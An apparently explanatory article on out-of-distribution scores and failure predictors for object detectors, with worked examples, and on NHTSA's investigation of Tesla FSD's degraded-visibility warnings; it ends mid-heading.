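Using several kinds of checks makes an attack harder because the damage has to pass all of them at once. If one check counts saturated pixels, another looks for road echoes and a third compares the lidar with the radar, a pattern that passes the first may fail the others. But researchers need to test the checks together, against someone who knows how each one works. Combining their separate detection rates from tests with mud would assume that they fail independently, while an attacker looks for cases where they all fail.

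## Out-of-distribution scores and failure predictors, tested on object detectors

The checks described so far mostly examine the sensor's data, but another group of monitors examines how the detector's neural network responds to those data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the training data an input is. A failure predictor is a second model that estimates whether the detector has missed something. Both can run on a frame in which the detector finds no objects, because the network still calculates thousands of internal values.

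### Five scores for unfamiliar input

Researchers developed most OOD scores for image classifiers. A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features, *z*, and then turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, *f*ₖ. Two common scores use only the logits. The maximum softmax probability converts them into probabilities and takes the highest:

max over *k* of exp(*f*ₖ) / Σ exp(*f*ⱼ)

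The energy score adds up the same exponentials and takes the logarithm:

log Σ exp(*f*ⱼ)

A low value of either score marks the image as unfamiliar. Suppose a ten-class classifier, shown a clear photograph of a dog, outputs a logit of 10 for "dog" and 0 for the other classes. The softmax probability is then 99.96% and the energy score is 10. If the classifier outputs 0 for every class on a grey image, the two scores fall to 10% and 2.3. If it instead outputs 3 for one class and 0 for the others, the probability is 69%, which looks fairly confident, but the energy score is only 3.4. The scores differ because the softmax probability depends only on the top logit's lead over the others, while the energy score also depends on how large the logits are.

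The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. It compares them with the average features μ of each class in the training data and keeps the smallest result:

min over classes of (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference from the average, divided by the variance. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar.

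The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new image's features to the *k*-th closest of the features stored from the training images. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to the detector YOLOv8 by averaging the detector's features over the image at each of three scales and setting *k* to 5.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) finds the directions in which the training features vary most. It splits a new feature vector *z* into a part *Pz* along those directions and a remainder, and measures the length of the remainder, ‖*z* − *Pz*‖. A long remainder means the image has a combination of features that the training images lacked. The full method turns this length into an extra logit for "unfamiliar", but Zimmermann and colleagues used the length itself, with 100 directions per scale.

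### A grey frame and an empty road

A uniformly grey frame, an obvious test case for a camera monitor, counts as familiar under some of these scores. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains why this happens with the Mahalanobis distance. Black or single-colour images contain little variation, so they often produce weak responses in the network and a short feature vector. In many networks, the length of the feature vector also differs widely between classes, which makes the shared covariance matrix too broad. The Mahalanobis distance from a short vector to the class averages is then small.

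For example, suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 4, and the average for "car" is (3, 0). A grey frame with the features (0.3, 0.4) has a distance of (2.7² + 0.4²)/4, or about 1.9. The average distance for the training images of cars is 2, so the grey frame is scored as slightly more typical of a car than the average training image.

To remedy this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before calculating the distance, so only its direction matters. The grey frame becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points 53 degrees away from the average car. This change consistently improved the Mahalanobis distance across 44 image classifiers and also helped with simple artificial images. It can still fail if the weak response to a grey frame points in a familiar direction.

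An object detector adds a complication because, unlike a classifier, it often has to answer "background". The table shows how each score is likely to respond in a detector. These predictions come from the formulas and from the tests on classifiers, so a particular detector may behave differently.

| Score | Grey frame | Clear, empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability or energy, object classes only | Low, so a warning | Also low, so a false alarm |
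| Softmax probability, including background | High, so no warning | High, so no warning |
| Mahalanobis distance | Often short, so no warning | Short if the training data include such roads |
| Nearest neighbour, normalised features | Long, unless the training data include similar frames | Short if the training data include such roads |
| ViM remainder, measured from zero | Short if the feature vector is short | Short if the training data include such roads |

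The two scores based on logits react to both frames in the same way. The feature scores are more likely to separate them, since tarmac and kerbs produce features even when the detector finds no objects. However, the training data may contain frames of dense fog or unlit roads that look much like the view through a covered lens.

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods on "unit tests", artificial images that should be easy to reject. They mention camera failure as one reason for the tests. Surprisingly many methods struggled, particularly those that did well on natural photographs. A good result on ordinary OOD benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a score will detect a dead camera.

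They also found that the photographs usually used to test for unfamiliar inputs often contained familiar objects. In Places, one such set of scenes, 59.5% of the photographs they could classify contained an object from the training classes. One photograph showed a pole beside an otherwise empty desert road. A strong classifier recognised the pole with high confidence, which was scored as an error, while a weaker one missed the pole and was scored as correctly rejecting the image. This scoring is the opposite of what a monitor for missed objects needs.

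### An unfamiliar image may be harmless

A detector may find every pedestrian in a clear photograph of an unfamiliar street with unusual buildings and vehicles. It may also miss a pedestrian in a dark coat in a night scene that closely resembles thousands of its training images. An OOD score would probably flag the first image but not the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well OOD scores identify ordinary COCO photographs in which a detector missed a person. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random image with a miss scores higher than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.543 and ViM 0.533, both barely better than guessing. On drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unusual images, they reached 0.689 and 0.662. Unfamiliarity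 is thus a useful warning sign when images differ greatly from the training data, but a poor predictor of the misses that occur in normal use.

The choice of benchmark can make the mismatch worse. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes two goals for a monitor of an image classifier. In new-class detection, the monitor should accept a blurred or noisy picture of a known class. In failure detection, it should accept that picture only if the classifier still identifies it correctly. All the OOD methods that *ImageNet-OOD* tested responded to the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, which is an error in new-class detection but often correct in failure detection.

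*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 methods, includes a version of the first goal called full-spectrum detection. The monitor has to reject new kinds of objects while accepting altered pictures of known ones, which was a significant challenge for all the methods. This goal makes sense for a classifier that copes well with blur, but it is the opposite of what a sensor check needs. A monitor that warns about 10% of blurred images would score better in a full-spectrum test than one that warns about 90%, but the one that warns about 90% would be far more useful for finding a lens that has lost focus.

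### When unfamiliar input can be learned

A monitor that learns only from familiar images has to recognise inputs of which it has no examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible in principle. They measure a monitor's overall error as

(1 − α) × *R*in + α × *R*out

where *R*in is the average error on familiar inputs, *R*out is the average error on unfamiliar ones and α is the weight given to the unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its models can achieve as the training set grows. This has to hold in every situation that the theory allows, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will occur.

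They prove that learning requires the following condition for every α:

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest *R*in + α × lowest *R*out

In other words, a single monitor must be able to do as well on both kinds of input together as separate monitors can on each kind alone. This condition can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose the training data contain dense fog that produces a uniformly grey image, and a film on the lens later produces exactly the same image. A monitor that accepts grey images makes no error on the fog, and one that rejects them makes no error on the film, so both terms on the right can be zero. But if the two cases have equal weight, any single monitor gets half of the answers wrong, even with more photographs of fog. Separating the cases requires a second measurement that differs between them, such as a radar echo or an exposure setting.

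Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when the two kinds of input do not overlap. It applies to models of limited capacity that accept infinitely many possible inputs. In this setting, the unfamiliar inputs could lie anywhere outside the training data, including very close to it.

The theory also shows that, under suitable conditions, learning is possible if a gap separates all unfamiliar inputs from all familiar ones. The nearest-neighbour method then succeeds with enough data. For fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, learning is possible exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 8-bit grey images with a million pixels has about 2.4 million digits. The guarantee concerns ever larger training sets, so any set a company could collect may still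 be too small.

Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work in every situation. Similarly, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Garov and Chaudhuri consider these results too pessimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), they study a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. Under this requirement, OOD detection becomes learnable in several cases where it otherwise is not.

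Engineers who build a sensor check can make the assumptions that Zhang and colleagues require, because they know many of the ways a lens gets dirty and can photograph examples, as Valeo did. Detecting those kinds of dirt is then ordinary supervised learning. The limits still apply to any kind of damage missing from the training data.

### Detecting the absence of what is known

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that successful OOD scores respond mainly to the absence of features the network knows, not to the presence of new ones. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and birds learns features for fur, beaks and wings. A motorbike activates few of them, so even the highest logit stays low.

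Their counts of active features fit this idea. A network trained on six classes of small photographs had, on average, about ten strongly active features for images of those classes and about six for images of four new classes.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to the background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes, including boats, dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including buses and cats, as new classes. They then blurred only the object in each photograph of a known class. Features that weakened under the blur must have depended on the object. In the new-class photograph with the lowest top logit, compared with the average for known images, the absence of these object features lowered that logit by 6.2, and all other kinds of features lowered it by 1.3. Across all 857 photographs of new classes, the missing object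 features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object should cause a false alarm, because its features disappear and the image seems new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by treating the blur as an extreme form of occlusion. The AUROC for telling known objects from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, so the network could hardly distinguish a hidden known object, such as a dog, from a visible new one, such as a cat.

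Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the highest logit would work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight even to features irrelevant to the class. It did in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.60 on one dataset and 0.81 against 0.45 on another. This result depends on the network, since Müller and Hein got good results with the Mahalanobis distance in some large modern classifiers, while Dietterich and Guyer used smaller, older ones.

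The hypothesis implies that a score based on object features would confuse an empty scene with a blinded camera, although the paper did not test object detectors. A clear road without traffic lacks the features of cars and pedestrians, and so does a grey frame, so the score will be low for both. A threshold strict enough to catch the grey frame will also trigger a warning on every empty road, and if developers relax it to stop these false alarms, the system will accept the blinded camera.

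Mud on part of the lens causes the opposite problem, because a clearly visible car on the left could keep the score high while mud covers the right. Dietterich and Guyer point out that an image with one familiar and one new object gets a high score for the same reason: the familiar object activates its usual features. They suggest scoring each object separately, but an area covered with mud contains no detected object to score. A monitor for dirt would have to score fixed tiles of the image instead, as with blur.

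One solution is to train the network on things that are present even without traffic, such as tarmac, kerbs, lane markings and the horizon. An empty road then has many familiar features and a grey frame has none, so these features serve as learned reference targets. Dietterich and Guyer's third experiment gives this idea some indirect support. When they trained a network on 80 classes in addition to the ten of interest, its AUROC for recognising new objects rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The method would still be weak on an unlit road at night, where the camera captures few of these features.

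### Training a model to predict misses

A failure predictor learns from the detector's mistakes rather than from how unfamiliar an input is. Developers run the trained detector on images in which people have marked the objects, and label a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one of them. The predictor then learns to estimate this label from the detector's internal features. Once trained, it needs no marked objects, so it can run in a car.

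Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built an early version for traffic signs that judged regions instead of whole frames. They had noticed that when their detector missed a sign, its internal features usually still responded strongly at the sign's position. Their program finds regions with strong responses where the detector has reported nothing, and collects the strongest response in each of 4,640 feature channels. A small classifier then uses these values to decide whether the region contains a missed sign.

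They trained this program on Belgian images and tested it on other Belgian images and on German ones. At a recall of 80%, its precision was 89.9% on the Belgian set and 90.8% on the German set. Two simpler methods reached 29% and 49% on the Belgian images. Simulated fog reduced the program's precision to 76.5% on the Belgian images and 79.3% on the German ones.

Rahman and colleagues also explain why lowering the detector's confidence threshold would not be an adequate substitute. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal weather, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog, the detector would have had to accept every candidate.

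The method works only if the features retain some trace of the sign. A blinded camera leaves no such trace, so the program has no region to examine and gives no warning. The published recall appears to omit signs that produce no response, because it counts missed signs only among the regions that respond strongly.

### LFA and TRIM

Two recent predictors evaluate each frame as a whole. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) takes features from four layers at different depths of a camera-based detector. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger structures such as whole objects. The program averages each layer's features over the entire image, and a small attention network learns how much weight to give each layer when predicting the error label.

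The tests of LFA used two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, and two sets of road images, KITTI and BDD100K. The table compares LFA with LFR, an existing method that uses only the last layer.

| Detector and data | LFA: AUROC | LFR: AUROC | LFA: error frames without a warning | LFR: error frames without a warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.912 | 0.891 | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.842 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
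| DETR, BDD100K | 0.805 | 0.774 | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.716 | 0.697 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in every case, but with DETR on KITTI it overlooked far more error frames than LFR at the chosen threshold. Its result in the last row is less impressive once false alarms are counted. Keser and Knoll give an F₁ score of 0.805 there, which implies that about 69% of LFA's warnings were correct. They do not report how common error frames were, but if two-thirds of the frames contained a miss, a monitor that warned about every frame would do almost as well, with a precision of 67% and an F₁ score of 0.80.

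In the test of DETR on KITTI, at least 59% of the frames must have been error frames, meaning that they contained a miss. LFR's figures imply a precision of 96%, which is possible with its AUROC only if misses were that common. Keser and Knoll attribute LFR's better result in this test to a small number of error frames, which does not fit these figures.

The labels contain errors too. In some of LFA's apparent false alarms, the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had missed. A missed object harms a monitor more when the detector misses it as well. If an annotator doesn't mark a pedestrian and the detector doesn't detect them, the frame is labeled "no error", and the predictor learns not to raise an alarm in such scenes.

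*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector. It summarises each feature channel by its mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles, so that processing a sequence of frames takes little compute. A small network then examines four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds. Error labels cover only a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. A frame counts as an error if the detector reports no matching object within 3 metres of a marked one.

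On 6,019 test frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, using four frames instead of one raised TRIM's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704, but false alarms remained very common. When TRIM caught half of the error frames, it also flagged 24% of the good ones. That share rose to 50% when it caught 80% of the error frames, and to 76% when it caught 95%.

At the 95% setting, TRIM would catch about 872 of the test's 918 error frames but also raise about 3,870 false alarms. Only 18% of its warnings would be correct, barely above the 15% of all frames that contained an error. About 1,275 frames would pass without a warning, and 46 of them, or 3.6%, would contain an error. TRIM can therefore identify about a fifth of the frames as noticeably safer than average, but its warnings add little information about the rest. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight addition to other evidence, not as an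 alarm on its own.

TRIM also predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as current ones. This may be only because errors tend to last. A detector that misses a car now will probably still miss it half a second later.

### KGFP and the images it rejects

Zimmermann and colleagues' method, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), compares the detector with a second network. This network, DINO, learned general visual features from a large collection of images without labels. KGFP feeds the same photograph to YOLOv8 and to DINO. One encoder condenses YOLOv8's features into 64 numbers and another does the same for DINO's. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors *a* and *b*:

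score = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

In training, the encoders learn to make the angle small when YOLOv8 has found every person and large when it has missed one. KGFP accepts a photograph only if the score is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 32 degrees. The researchers used ordinary photographs to set this threshold, so that KGFP would reject 5% of the ones in which YOLOv8 had found every person.

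The researchers wanted the monitor to warn by default, which sensibly reverses the detector's own default of reporting nothing. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine that typically varies by about 0.125 around zero, so a score above 0.843 is extremely unlikely by chance. However, the trained encoders do not necessarily turn a grey frame into random vectors. They could map it to two vectors that happen to agree, and the researchers did not test this.

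On COCO photographs, KGFP's AUROC was 0.929, far above those of the OOD scores. YOLOv8's recall was 84.5% on the photographs KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% on all of them. Much of this gain comes from training on labelled failures. When an ordinary network trained on the same features and labels, but without the angle, chose which photographs to accept, recall was 83.7%. It was 69.1% when the network used only DINO's features.

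The results were much weaker on COCO-O, a collection of unusual images, with the same threshold:

| Images | YOLOv8 alone | After KGFP | After nearest neighbour | After ViM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
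| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| COCO-O average | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |

KGFP beat the nearest-neighbour score by 1.4 percentage points on average, but did worse on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its own results show 34.2% on unfamiliar ones. In bad weather, the test condition most relevant to a vehicle, YOLOv8 still missed 28.6% of the people in the photographs that KGFP accepted.

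All these percentages leave out the people in rejected photographs, so they are hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of photographs the monitor accepts. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report the coverage. Suppose, for example, that a test contains 1,000 people and the detector finds 643 of them.

| Measure | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People in accepted images | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
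| Of these, people found | 643 | 507 | 169 |
| Recall among accepted images | 64.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| People in rejected images | 0 | 400 | 800 |

Monitors A and B have the same recall among accepted images, but the images B rejects contain twice as many people. A monitor that accepted only one photograph, showing one easily visible person, would score 100% on this measure. Clinics face a similar trade-off when software rejects a patient's photographs, because the patient still needs an examination.

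The published figures show that KGFP rejected photographs containing at least 2,580 people, or 24% of everyone marked, and the true number is probably higher. YOLOv8 missed about 3,850 people in total. Even if every person it found was in an accepted photograph, a recall of 84.5% means that it missed only about 1,270 people in those photographs. The rest of the people it missed must have been in rejected ones.

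For the same reason, the researchers' claim of 56.6% fewer overlooked people could mislead. The miss rate fell by that much, from 35.7% to 15.5%, among the photographs KGFP accepted. KGFP does not change the detector's output, so it found none of the people the detector missed. Whether those people are safer depends on what the system does after KGFP rejects a photograph, such as slowing the car or consulting another sensor.

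### Missing from the tests: empty frames and blinded sensors

None of these tests shows whether a failure predictor can tell an empty scene from a blinded sensor. The COCO test for KGFP used only photographs with at least one marked person, so an empty output was always wrong. A monitor that simply rejected every empty output would never give a false alarm on that test, but it would give one on every clear road.

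TRIM's label rule counts a frame as "no error" if the corridor in front of the car contains no marked object. Yatbaz and colleagues do not report these frames separately, so the false alarm rate on an empty road is unknown. Keser and Knoll also give no separate results for frames without objects. Rahman and colleagues added simulated fog and rain, and COCO-O includes bad weather, but none of the four studies tested a covered lens, a dead lidar or a frozen frame.

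Crowded scenes could also make a predictor look better than it would be on a quiet road. A frame with 20 objects offers 20 chances for a miss, so a predictor can do better than guessing by learning to recognise crowds. There is a possible sign of this in TRIM's test, where a simple monitor that warned when the detector's highest confidence score was low had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that error frames contain more objects, and therefore higher top scores. A monitor that warned when the top score was high would have reached 0.564 on the same frames, but it would never warn about an empty output.

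This estimate generously assumes that TRIM would work as well on the quiet road from the earlier example as it did on the nuScenes frames. Without TRIM, an empty output on that road leaves a 0.66% probability that an object is present. At the setting that catches 95% of errors, the absence of a warning would lower this to 0.14%. However, TRIM would also give a warning on about three-quarters of the frames with a clear road, so a warning would raise the probability only to 0.82% and give the car little reason to react.

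Adding blinded frames to the training data would not be enough, because the usual label records only whether the detector made an error. If the lens is covered while the road is empty, the detector has missed nothing, and the frame is labelled "no error". On the quiet road this is true of 90% of blinded frames, so a perfectly trained predictor would correctly give a blinded camera a 10% probability of a miss, and a monitor with a 50% threshold would not warn. The predictor also needs a label for whether the sensor could have shown an object if one had been there.

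If LFA is trained without blinded frames, its output on them is hard to predict. Kang and colleagues found that ruined images push image classifiers towards a constant output. If the same happens with LFA, its output would be near 50%, because its training gives both labels equal total weight. At a threshold of 50%, a warning would then be little better than chance.

A suitable test would combine working and blinded sensors with empty and occupied roads, and report all four combinations separately. The monitor should accept a working sensor on an empty road and warn about a blinded one on either kind of road. Tests with a working sensor on an occupied road would show how many of the detector's ordinary misses the monitor catches. The test also needs enough independent examples, because a monitor that warned about all of 300 separately blinded sensors could still have a true miss rate as high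 as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

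## Road crashes and the federal investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's driver assistance system, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. A monitor, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls the degradation detection system, should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 whether it does. NHTSA's documents concern impaired cameras in real traffic, which the tests of failure predictors left out. However, the documents cover only crashes, and Tesla has kept much of its own data confidential.

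### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that led to the investigation. In each one, a Tesla with FSD on crashed after entering an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. NHTSA learned of all four through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance.

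NHTSA then opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, the same day in a companion notice. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

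NHTSA also changed its description of the alleged defect. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure "to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes a failure of FSD's degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" in reduced visibility. The investigation now centres on that detection system, so a car that warned its driver early and then failed to brake would fit the 2024 wording better than the current one.

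| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Period before a crash in which FSD must have been on at some point | 30 s | 15 s |

The number of vehicles is an estimate of how many Teslas have FSD, not of how many monitors have failed. The shorter period excludes some crashes that the 2024 definition would have counted, such as one in which the driver switched FSD off 20 seconds before impact. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related, in addition to the nine.

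NHTSA considers visibility reduced only if the car cannot correct the problem itself. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure changes with some bright light. The definition lists airborne matter and light sources as examples of what can reduce visibility. NHTSA mentions dirt on a lens only in a question about camera cleaning, so the investigation covers only some of the ways a sensor can be blinded.

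### What NHTSA has found so far

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system did not detect that its view was degraded, did not alert the driver early enough to react, or both. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

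When FSD missed the vehicle ahead, it may still have detected lane markings or cars in other lanes, so its output was not necessarily empty. The effect on the car's speed would be the same as if it were. NHTSA has not published the detector's outputs, so the documents don't show whether the vehicle was invisible in the images or the network missed it in usable ones. Because these crashes happened in similar surroundings, poor visibility is a likely cause.

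NHTSA's summary also combines crashes in which the monitor never detected the glare with crashes in which it detected the glare but alerted the driver too late, and NHTSA does not say how many there were of each. Tesla would need a better glare detector to address missed glare, but a faster decision or a more noticeable alert might be enough to address late alerts.

Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to remove radar from its sensor system in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started to develop an update the next day. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

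This estimate is weak evidence for or against the update's effectiveness. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning that still came too late, so the update would not necessarily have prevented the three crashes. Tesla also did the analysis itself. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, but it extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

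NHTSA has not determined that a defect exists. The engineering analysis is meant to provide the evidence for deciding whether one does. The findings above are concerns based on the crashes NHTSA has reviewed so far.

### Why nine crashes do not give a warning rate

A driver who takes over after a good warning usually has no crash to report, so the nine crashes leave out most of the monitor's successes. In the invented example below, two monitors of very different quality have the same number of crashes.

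| Invented counts | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encounters with blinding glare, fog or dust | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters with a timely warning | 9,900 | 100 |
| Encounters without one | 100 | 900 |
| Crashes among these | 9 | 9 |
| Share with a timely warning | 99% | 10% |

The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. More crashes would not by themselves show that the monitor warns less often, because the number of encounters would still be unknown.

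The July 2026 request will fill only part of this gap. NHTSA asked for the fleet's monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility. It could use these figures to calculate crashes per million miles with FSD, but not the rate in fog.

### How far a car travels during a late warning

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) towards a vehicle that has stopped in its lane. Suppose also that the driver starts to brake 1.5 seconds after a warning, and that the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 45 metres before braking starts and another 64 metres before it stops, a total of 109 metres. To avoid a collision, the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle at its original speed.

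| Time from warning to obstacle at constant speed | Distance left | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | Impact at 108 km/h |
| 2 s | 60 m | Impact at 95 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | Impact at 59 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | Car stops 11 m short |

With one second's warning, the car hits the obstacle before the driver brakes. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs each warning one second earlier for the same result. NHTSA has not published the warning times for the nine crashes, so their rows in the table are unknown, but the phrase "immediately before the crash" suggests the upper rows.

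To be useful, a warning about dense fog has to come when the fog begins, before the detector has trouble with a particular object. If visibility is 60 metres, a stopped vehicle first appears two seconds ahead, to the driver as well as the camera. Under the assumptions above, a driver can stop within 60 metres only from about 73 kilometres per hour or less. The driver therefore needs time to slow down before an obstacle comes into view.

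The car also keeps moving while the monitor confirms a problem. If the monitor waits for two seconds of poor frames to avoid a false alarm, a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. Low sun may leave even less time, since a car can round a bend and suddenly face it. The car may then have to start slowing down by itself while the driver takes over.

### The measurements NHTSA has requested

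The July 2026 letter contains 24 requests, and several of them amount to a test plan for a monitor. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, NHTSA asked Tesla for the time

- from the first view of the obscuration to its recognition;
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection to the driver's alert;
- from the alert to disengagement.

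If the system takes 1.5 seconds to recognise reduced visibility and another half second to alert the driver, who then takes 1.5 seconds to brake, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 105 metres before braking begins. A shorter alert delay would not help much if recognition remained slow, and a single figure for the total delay would not show how long each step takes. NHTSA also asked whether the car slows down, brakes or steers at or before disengagement, and which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise at all.

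NHTSA also wants the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the density of the fog or the visibility range. These distances would show when a warning is necessary. If FSD could not detect a stopped car in a certain fog until it was 60 metres away, it could not stop in time from 108 kilometres per hour even if it braked at once, because braking takes 64 metres.

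NHTSA requested data on two versions of the monitor, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency does not explain how they work, but it treats both as trained classifiers in its questions. Tesla has to give the sizes of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also has to supply ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, the trigger threshold, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.

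All four counts are necessary because a monitor that never warns can still have high accuracy. If 1,000 of the 100,000 video clips in a test set show degraded visibility, that monitor is right about the other 99,000, so its accuracy is 99%.

| Invented counts | Never warns | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Degraded clips with a warning (true positives) | 0 | 700 | 950 |
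| Degraded clips without one (false negatives) | 1,000 | 300 | 50 |
| Clear clips with a warning (false positives) | 0 | 99 | 1,980 |
| Clear clips without one (true negatives) | 99,000 | 98,901 | 97,020 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | – | 88% | 32% |

The strict threshold is 99.6% accurate and the loose one 98.0%. By this measure, the loose threshold is worse than never warning, although it catches 95% of the degraded clips. Fog, glare and dust also need separate counts. If 900 of the 1,000 degraded clips showed fog and only ten showed dust, a monitor could miss all ten dust clips and still catch 99% of the degraded clips.

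Even these counts would not be conclusive, because they depend on correctly labeled clips, and someone has to decide how much glare makes a view "degraded". The label should depend on what the version of FSD in use can still detect. If Tesla labeled clips only by whether they looked foggy to a person, the monitor could match the labels closely and still fail to predict when FSD would miss a vehicle.

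### False braking and the choice of threshold

If the threshold for detecting reduced visibility is too loose, false detections can make the car brake or slow down on a clear road. NHTSA asked Tesla to identify every public FSD update since 1 April 2023 in which it tried to reduce these false detections and the braking or slowing they cause. For each update, Tesla has to describe the method, such as a new threshold, more training data or better labels, and any effect on false negatives and true positives.

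This request could reveal whether Tesla made FSD smoother in a way that weakened its warnings. In the example above, moving from the loose threshold to the strict one removes 1,881 false warnings and adds 250 misses. Drivers would notice the drop in false warnings every day, but they would notice the added misses only in fog or glare, and then perhaps only after a crash.

The better threshold depends on what the car does after a warning. A false positive is a nuisance if the car only shows a small message, but it can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes hard on a motorway. Nascimento and colleagues also linked phantom objects to higher odds of a collision in their junction simulations. One compromise would be to use separate thresholds, so that the car slows down when poor visibility is moderately likely and hands over control when it is very likely.

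Retraining can reduce both false alarms and misses, so fewer false alarms do not necessarily mean more misses. To find out whether misses increased, Tesla would have to run the old and new versions on the same clips. NHTSA has requested such comparisons and an explanation of "regressions", a term that Tesla's internal documents often use as a measure of performance. In ordinary software development, a regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it.

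### From a red alert with a chime to a yellow one without

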